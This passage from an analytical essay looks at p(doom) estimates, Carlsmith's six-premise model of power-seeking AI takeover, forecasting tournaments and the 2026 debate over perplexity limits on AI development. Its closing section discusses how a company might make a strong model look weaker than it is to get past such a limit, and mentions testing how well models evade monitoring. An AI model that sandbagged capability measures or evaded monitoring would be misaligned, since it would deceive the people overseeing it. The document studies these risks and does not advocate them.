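Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give an interviewer a p(doom). He wasn't confident in his answer, and he objected that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are.

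Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would tell a listener more about how they expect things to go wrong, but the question isn't obviously easier to answer. Commenters on the post asked whose policy it would be, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. One thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover and never estimate it. This commenter found it most useful to estimate the risk under different assumptions about the technology and about what people do to make it safe, which is close to what Yudkowsky asks for in his first complaint.

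### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is correct for a population of just over eight billion, but the result depends on the 0.1%, which Gowers only supposes.

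The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a more ambitious version of this reasoning. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future should be a priority, often rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. If it stayed there for a million years, surviving the present century would matter enormously. If the risk were instead 20% in every century, humanity would last only about five centuries on average, and surviving this one would gain relatively little. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is unlikely to be true, because the risk would have to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and never rise again. Some longtermists answer that even a 1% chance that it is true is enough, given the stakes.

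Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that this assigns a probability without offering new evidence. He argues that anyone can invent scenarios with huge stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless such scenarios exist and they exclude one another, so most must be extremely improbable, and giving any one of them 1% requires an argument.

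Richard Yetter-Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad quotes, replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said his figures were "illustrative" and were there to explain how expected value works. He objected that Thorstad's earlier paper had called the evidence for the time of perils inconclusive and treated that as enough to dismiss the hypothesis, when a hypothesis that is probably false can still determine what we should do. He also thought the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols.

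They could agree on the arithmetic. Suppose the hypothesis, if true, makes preventing extinction a million times more valuable. If the hypothesis has a 1% probability, the expected value is still about ten thousand times higher. If the probability is one in a billion, the expected value rises by only a thousandth. So the argument depends on which probability is right, and an illustrative figure cannot settle that. Defending spending on AI safety by saying that p(doom) must surely be at least 1% has the same problem. Thorstad's complaint has much less force against someone who gives detailed reasons for a figure.

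### What a number adds to words

People who refuse to give a number usually describe the risk in words instead, which can hide a very large disagreement. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group concerned about AI put the probability that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups could truthfully have called extinction "unlikely".

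*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities without a mathematical model. Everyone accepts that experts without such a model can still meaningfully say that humanity "probably" won't land on Mars before 2050, and a percentage expresses the same kind of judgment more exactly. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the number mainly as a way to start a conversation. An AI company employee who says "less than 1%" may never have heard the main arguments, whereas one who says "80%" has probably heard them and would do better to discuss what to do about the risk. The post concedes that people mean different things by the term and adjust their answers to fit those of others.

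Some people give a range. Wright reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%. A range conveys uncertainty more honestly than a single figure, but it reveals no more of the reasoning and is even harder to prove wrong. Lohn thinks full probability distributions also fall short, because an expert has to choose a shape for them that the evidence seldom justifies.

### Splitting the estimate into premises

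Publishing the steps is a better answer to Yudkowsky's complaint about hidden reasoning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Several reviewers, including Thorstad, then gave their own numbers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation become possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
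| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some of them seek power and do great harm, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
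| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 0.00002%** |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 200,000, but Thorstad was the more confident of the two that such AI would be possible by 2070. Nearly all of the gap comes from their answers to two questions. They differ by a factor of 400 on how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and by a factor of 80 on whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human control. They could usefully argue about those questions, which nobody could have found by comparing the totals. Nanda also reviewed the report and gave numbers that came to about 9%, so his later refusal does not show that he objects to every estimate.

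Carlsmith prefers numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because they make disagreement more productive, but warns readers to treat them as very tentative. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for each premise gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%. The central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood, and by May 2022 it was above 10%.

The method can also distort the answer. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the product. Five premises at 90% each give 59%, and ten give 35%. When people estimate the later premises, they may also fail to fully imagine a world in which the earlier ones are true. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is only a lower bound. Carlsmith checked his result with a three-premise version and again got about 5%, but he doubted that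 this removed much of the bias because he was used to thinking in terms of six.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much an estimate can depend on the method. Its author had assigned probabilities to 11 claims and arrived at 37.5%. That seemed far too high, so the author applied several corrections for bias, which reduced it to 3.38%. A year later the author decided that the corrections had been completely wrong. Most of the increase to 17.42% came from this change of method, and only a modest part came from new evidence.

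Splitting an estimate up also helps a little with the Cosmos Institute's objection, because by 2070 we should know whether companies can build the kind of AI that Carlsmith describes. But the later premises concern events that we might observe only when it is too late. Thorstad's demand for evidence applies to each premise separately, since the product of six unsupported numbers is also unsupported.

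### Estimates to argue with

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends collecting many people's estimates in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Politicians who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Karger thinks that a "reference set of probabilities" gives them a starting point, even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong. Economists have similarly asked forecasters about inflation at regular intervals since the 1960s, which lets them see how expectations change. But economists later find out what inflation was and can see which forecasters did well.

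Karger admits that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities reliably. He also accepts that policymakers find it hard to act on a "black box number" and prefer analysts who can explain the mechanisms behind a forecast.

The study of concerned people and sceptics shows both the value and the limits of this approach. The 22 participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Researchers asked them how their estimates would change if various things happened by 2030, hoping to find events that would bring the groups together. The answer to the best single question would have closed only about one of the 25 percentage points between them. But the groups were much closer on a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, to which the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous,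 which could not be seen from either group's figure for 2100.

### Choosing without good probabilities

Governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone can produce a reliable p(doom). Price and Connelly (2023) wrote *Nature and the Machines* in reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. They propose that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. NASA's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

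For AI, Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times higher. By this standard it makes no difference whether they or the AI experts were right, and a range would do as well as a single figure. But the standard is hard to apply, because a risk per flight is not comparable to a risk over most of a century, and nobody could show that an unprecedented danger is below one in ten million. Even Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is twice that limit.

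In a 2024 revision of the piece, Price adds that people who have to make a choice cannot avoid using rough probabilities. A government that leaves AI companies alone while it waits for better estimates has also made a choice. Yetter-Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues that uncertainty about such high stakes is enough to justify caution and research. This argument requires only that the risk be too large to neglect, not that anyone give a precise figure. It could persuade a government to pay for safety research, but a government considering whether to halt AI development would still need some idea of how large the risk is.

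## How well Porter's thesis fits the AI safety field

Porter's thesis partly fits p(doom). A fairly small group of people makes an alarming claim, expresses it in numbers, and wants governments to act on it. In *The Quantification Trap* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht cites Porter among others and describes how numbers usually gain authority: experts summarise a complicated situation for distant decision makers, agree on standards of measurement, and so come to seem objective. Recht is writing about society in general and doesn't mention p(doom). People who quote a p(doom) have skipped the step of agreeing on standards.

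A field that has numbers and an audience for them fits Porter's thesis only if powerful outsiders distrust its members, the members give up discretion by following public rules, and disputes lead to a standard method.

### Whether outsiders distrust the field

Academics have distrusted people who work on AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics dismissed them as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares this distrust to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

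The field also does much of its work outside the institutions that usually lead people to trust researchers. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where they worked, they studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Many researchers post their findings on LessWrong because they find peer review too slow. According to Transformer's article, the field thereby gave up "the inherited legitimacy of academia".

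Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the study in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and add that nobody should defer to the "self-styled AI safety community" on AI safety. They were Ahmed's colleagues at Princeton and thanked Ahmed for feedback on the longer paper behind their essay, so the two works are not independent. But they are outsiders refusing to defer to the community, and Porter calls a community weak when that happens.

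Distrust alone does not put a field under pressure, though. Railway companies could make the Army Corps of Engineers explain its figures at congressional hearings. Academics who thought AI safety was fringe could not force the AI safety field to do the same, because it did not need their money. Much of its funding came from donors who already shared its worries and had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024.

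The field needed to convince outsiders once it wanted governments to act. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. By September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an "esoteric" debate over p(doom) had become pressing for lawmakers and investors. People had been quoting p(doom) figures for years by then.

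It is also unclear who belongs to the weak community. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose opinions fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and others expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5 (strongest), that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This basic idea in AI safety is that AI systems with very different goals would all find some of the same things useful, such as protecting themselves.

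Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with such ideas than from disagreement with them. But knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worried people may also be more likely to read about AI safety in the first place. The two clusters also overlap. Some 77% of respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

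Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. If the results are roughly right, AI safety is a small group within a larger profession, and many of the outsiders who distrust it are other AI experts, which would fit Porter's thesis. But Hinton and Bengio are also worried, and few AI scientists have more prestige. Whether the community looks strong or weak therefore depends on whether it includes them. A defender of the thesis has to decide who belongs to the community before looking at who uses numbers, or the thesis will be too easy to confirm.

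### Numbers among like-minded people

Porter expects numbers to matter most between strangers. P(doom) began as shorthand on LessWrong, whose regular members shared a vocabulary and many assumptions. They used it for over a decade before politicians took an interest. Porter would expect a group like this to rely on unstated judgment rather than numbers.

Porter explains the use of numbers mainly by pressure from distrustful outsiders. Distance alone could partly explain why forum members use percentages, since most are strangers who know each other by username, and a percentage lets them compare opinions without being acquainted. But that explanation doesn't involve distrustful outsiders, so it fits only part of Porter's account.

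A simpler explanation is that many people on LessWrong were in the habit of Bayesian reasoning, which treats learning as the revision of probabilities. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If this person sees evidence that is three times as probable in a world heading for doom, the odds become 3 to 9, and p(doom) rises to 25%. Nobody can use the rule without a number to start from. People with this habit will put a probability on extinction whether or not anyone distrusts them.

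If distrust led the AI safety field to adopt p(doom) estimates, its members should rely on numbers most when they address sceptical outsiders. If habit did, they should use numbers most among themselves and might drop them in public.

Their best-known public appeal, the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, had no number in it. Published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on 30 May 2023, it called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its force came from its signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that the government was looking at it very carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt" because it contains no pretence of measurement.

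The organisers also wanted broad agreement, and leaving out a probability let people with a p(doom) of 2% and people with one of 50% sign the same sentence. So the omission does not show that they thought a figure would be unpersuasive, but it does suggest that they had no common figure to offer, whereas the Corps of Engineers could give Congress a ratio for each dam.

### A figure with a name attached

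Two engineers who apply the same cost-benefit rules to the same dam should get the same ratio, but no such rules exist for estimating p(doom). Even when Carlsmith and Thorstad assigned probabilities to the same six premises, their overall estimates differed by a factor of more than 200,000.

Experts also keep their full discretion when they give a p(doom). American accountants generally ended up not saying whether a firm was sound, whereas someone who gives a p(doom) offers little besides an overall opinion.

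Hubinger's estimate shows how much can depend on who is speaking. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. Fortune (2026) quotes the estimate as "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) also reports Hubinger's view that current risks are low.

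Axios wrote that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger supported it, and identified Hubinger as the leader of Anthropic's alignment science team. A day later, Fortune listed this support as one of the differences between this episode and earlier resignations. An anonymous forum member with the same p(doom) would be unlikely to have made the news. The word "personally" also presents the figure as one person's judgment, which an engineer defending a benefit-cost ratio would try to avoid.

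Listeners may have believed Hubinger partly because the remark seemed to go against Anthropic's interests. Transformer's article suggests a less flattering interpretation of such warnings, in which company leaders describe the dangers of AI and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. Either way, listeners are deciding whether to trust a person. In Porter's terms this is expert judgment, although it is expressed as a percentage.

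A weaker version of Porter's thesis might still apply. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that probabilities usually come from some sound method, so people tend to take a quantified risk more seriously than one described in words, even if the number is a guess. P(doom) may therefore benefit from trust that insurers and engineers earned by following rules. Porter's parapsychologists hoped significance tests would bring them similar trust, though they had to calculate their numbers rather than guess them. An experiment could test for this effect by showing people Hubinger's warning with and without the "10 percent".

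### What officials and sceptics do with the numbers

Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to argue that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

This resembles Porter's "technology of distance" in that a number passes from specialists to an official who cannot judge their work. But the benefit-cost ratio still had a clear meaning when it reached Congress, where everyone knew that a project needed a ratio above one. No statute or custom establishes what should follow from a p(doom) of 15%, so Khan could find it reassuring while other people found it terrifying.

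Sceptics also choose numbers without a stated rule. Narayanan and Kapoor write that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimistic, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 25 times that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor don't explain why they would set it there rather than at 0.15% or 0.0015%.

They are only saying how they would use a word, not claiming to know whether the real risk is above or below 0.015%. Still, a factor of a thousand makes their disagreement with Khan sound more exact than "far too high" would. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has also given a p(doom), which Field cites as below 1%. Porter's thesis gives no reason to expect a number from an expert of LeCun's standing. Perhaps sceptics give numbers because the people they are arguing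 with do. The railway companies likewise argued about the Corps's freight forecasts.

### Scored tournaments

Forecasting tournaments come closer to mechanical objectivity, because anyone who has the forecasts and the outcomes can calculate the same Brier score. The score is only a way to grade forecasts, though, so forecasters still use discretion in making them. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters reached very different medians under the same rules.

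Organisers cannot grade forecasts of extinction in any reasonable time. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Researchers tried this method on questions they could check, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, and found the forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method's inventors assume that forecasters have no better way to guess each other's answers than to work hard on the question itself.

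Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for extinction by AI, where there is little evidence and the first tournament's medians are public. A forecaster who privately estimates 10% but expects everyone else to say 3% will do best by saying 3%. After a few tournaments the estimates might agree closely and still all be wrong. They would then be objective in Porter's sense, because the answer would no longer depend on whom the organisers asked.

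### A common measure for AI companies

In November 2026 AI companies began to argue over a number that, unlike p(doom), is calculated by a rule. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's scores on a measure called perplexity and proposed that developers use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

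Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a text piece by piece, where a piece is a word or part of one. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n pieces that actually came next, then

loss = −[ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(pₙ)]/n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity is better. Apart from its sign, the loss is the same logarithmic score that tournaments use to grade forecasters, but a text supplies as many outcomes as needed, and anyone with the model and the text can repeat the calculation.

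On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, as measured by perplexity. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they argued cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

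Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to write code and solve problems. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

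Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for some older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137. A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

The dispute resembles the one over the Kings River dam. The Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation could not settle anything with their figures because they measured benefits differently. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate loss on their own data and in their own units. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that companies also divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms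 add up to 200 for each. If one company divides the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 80, their losses are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2.

A shared test could remove this difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could produce such a test fairly easily. They support the proposal even as it stands, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI down.

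Companies that accepted a limit would also give up discretion, since they could no longer decide alone when to train a stronger model. Distrust matters here too, because no company wants to hold back while its rivals secretly keep training. Porter's thesis fits this episode better than anything about p(doom).

But the comparison fails on who applies the pressure. Congress had already made the benefit-cost ratio decisive when the two agencies fought over how to calculate it, and the Bureau of the Budget and the courts later examined their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves voluntarily and could stop. Their leaders are asking for common limits, whereas Porter's accountants and engineers would have preferred to keep their freedom.

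Perplexity also doesn't directly measure danger, whereas the benefit-cost ratio was meant to show whether a dam was worth building. Nobody has a formula that turns perplexity into a probability of catastrophe, so Pachocki and Kaplan could agree on every model's perplexity and still have completely different p(doom)s. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

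A common measure would still leave a lot of room for judgment. A limit would forbid low perplexity, so a company might try to make a strong model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite if a Z appeared in the test, because it had given that piece a probability of zero. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might find it hard to say whether a company was cheating if it trained a model to predict several pieces at once. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring. Governments and rival companies would then have to trust the auditors' judgment.
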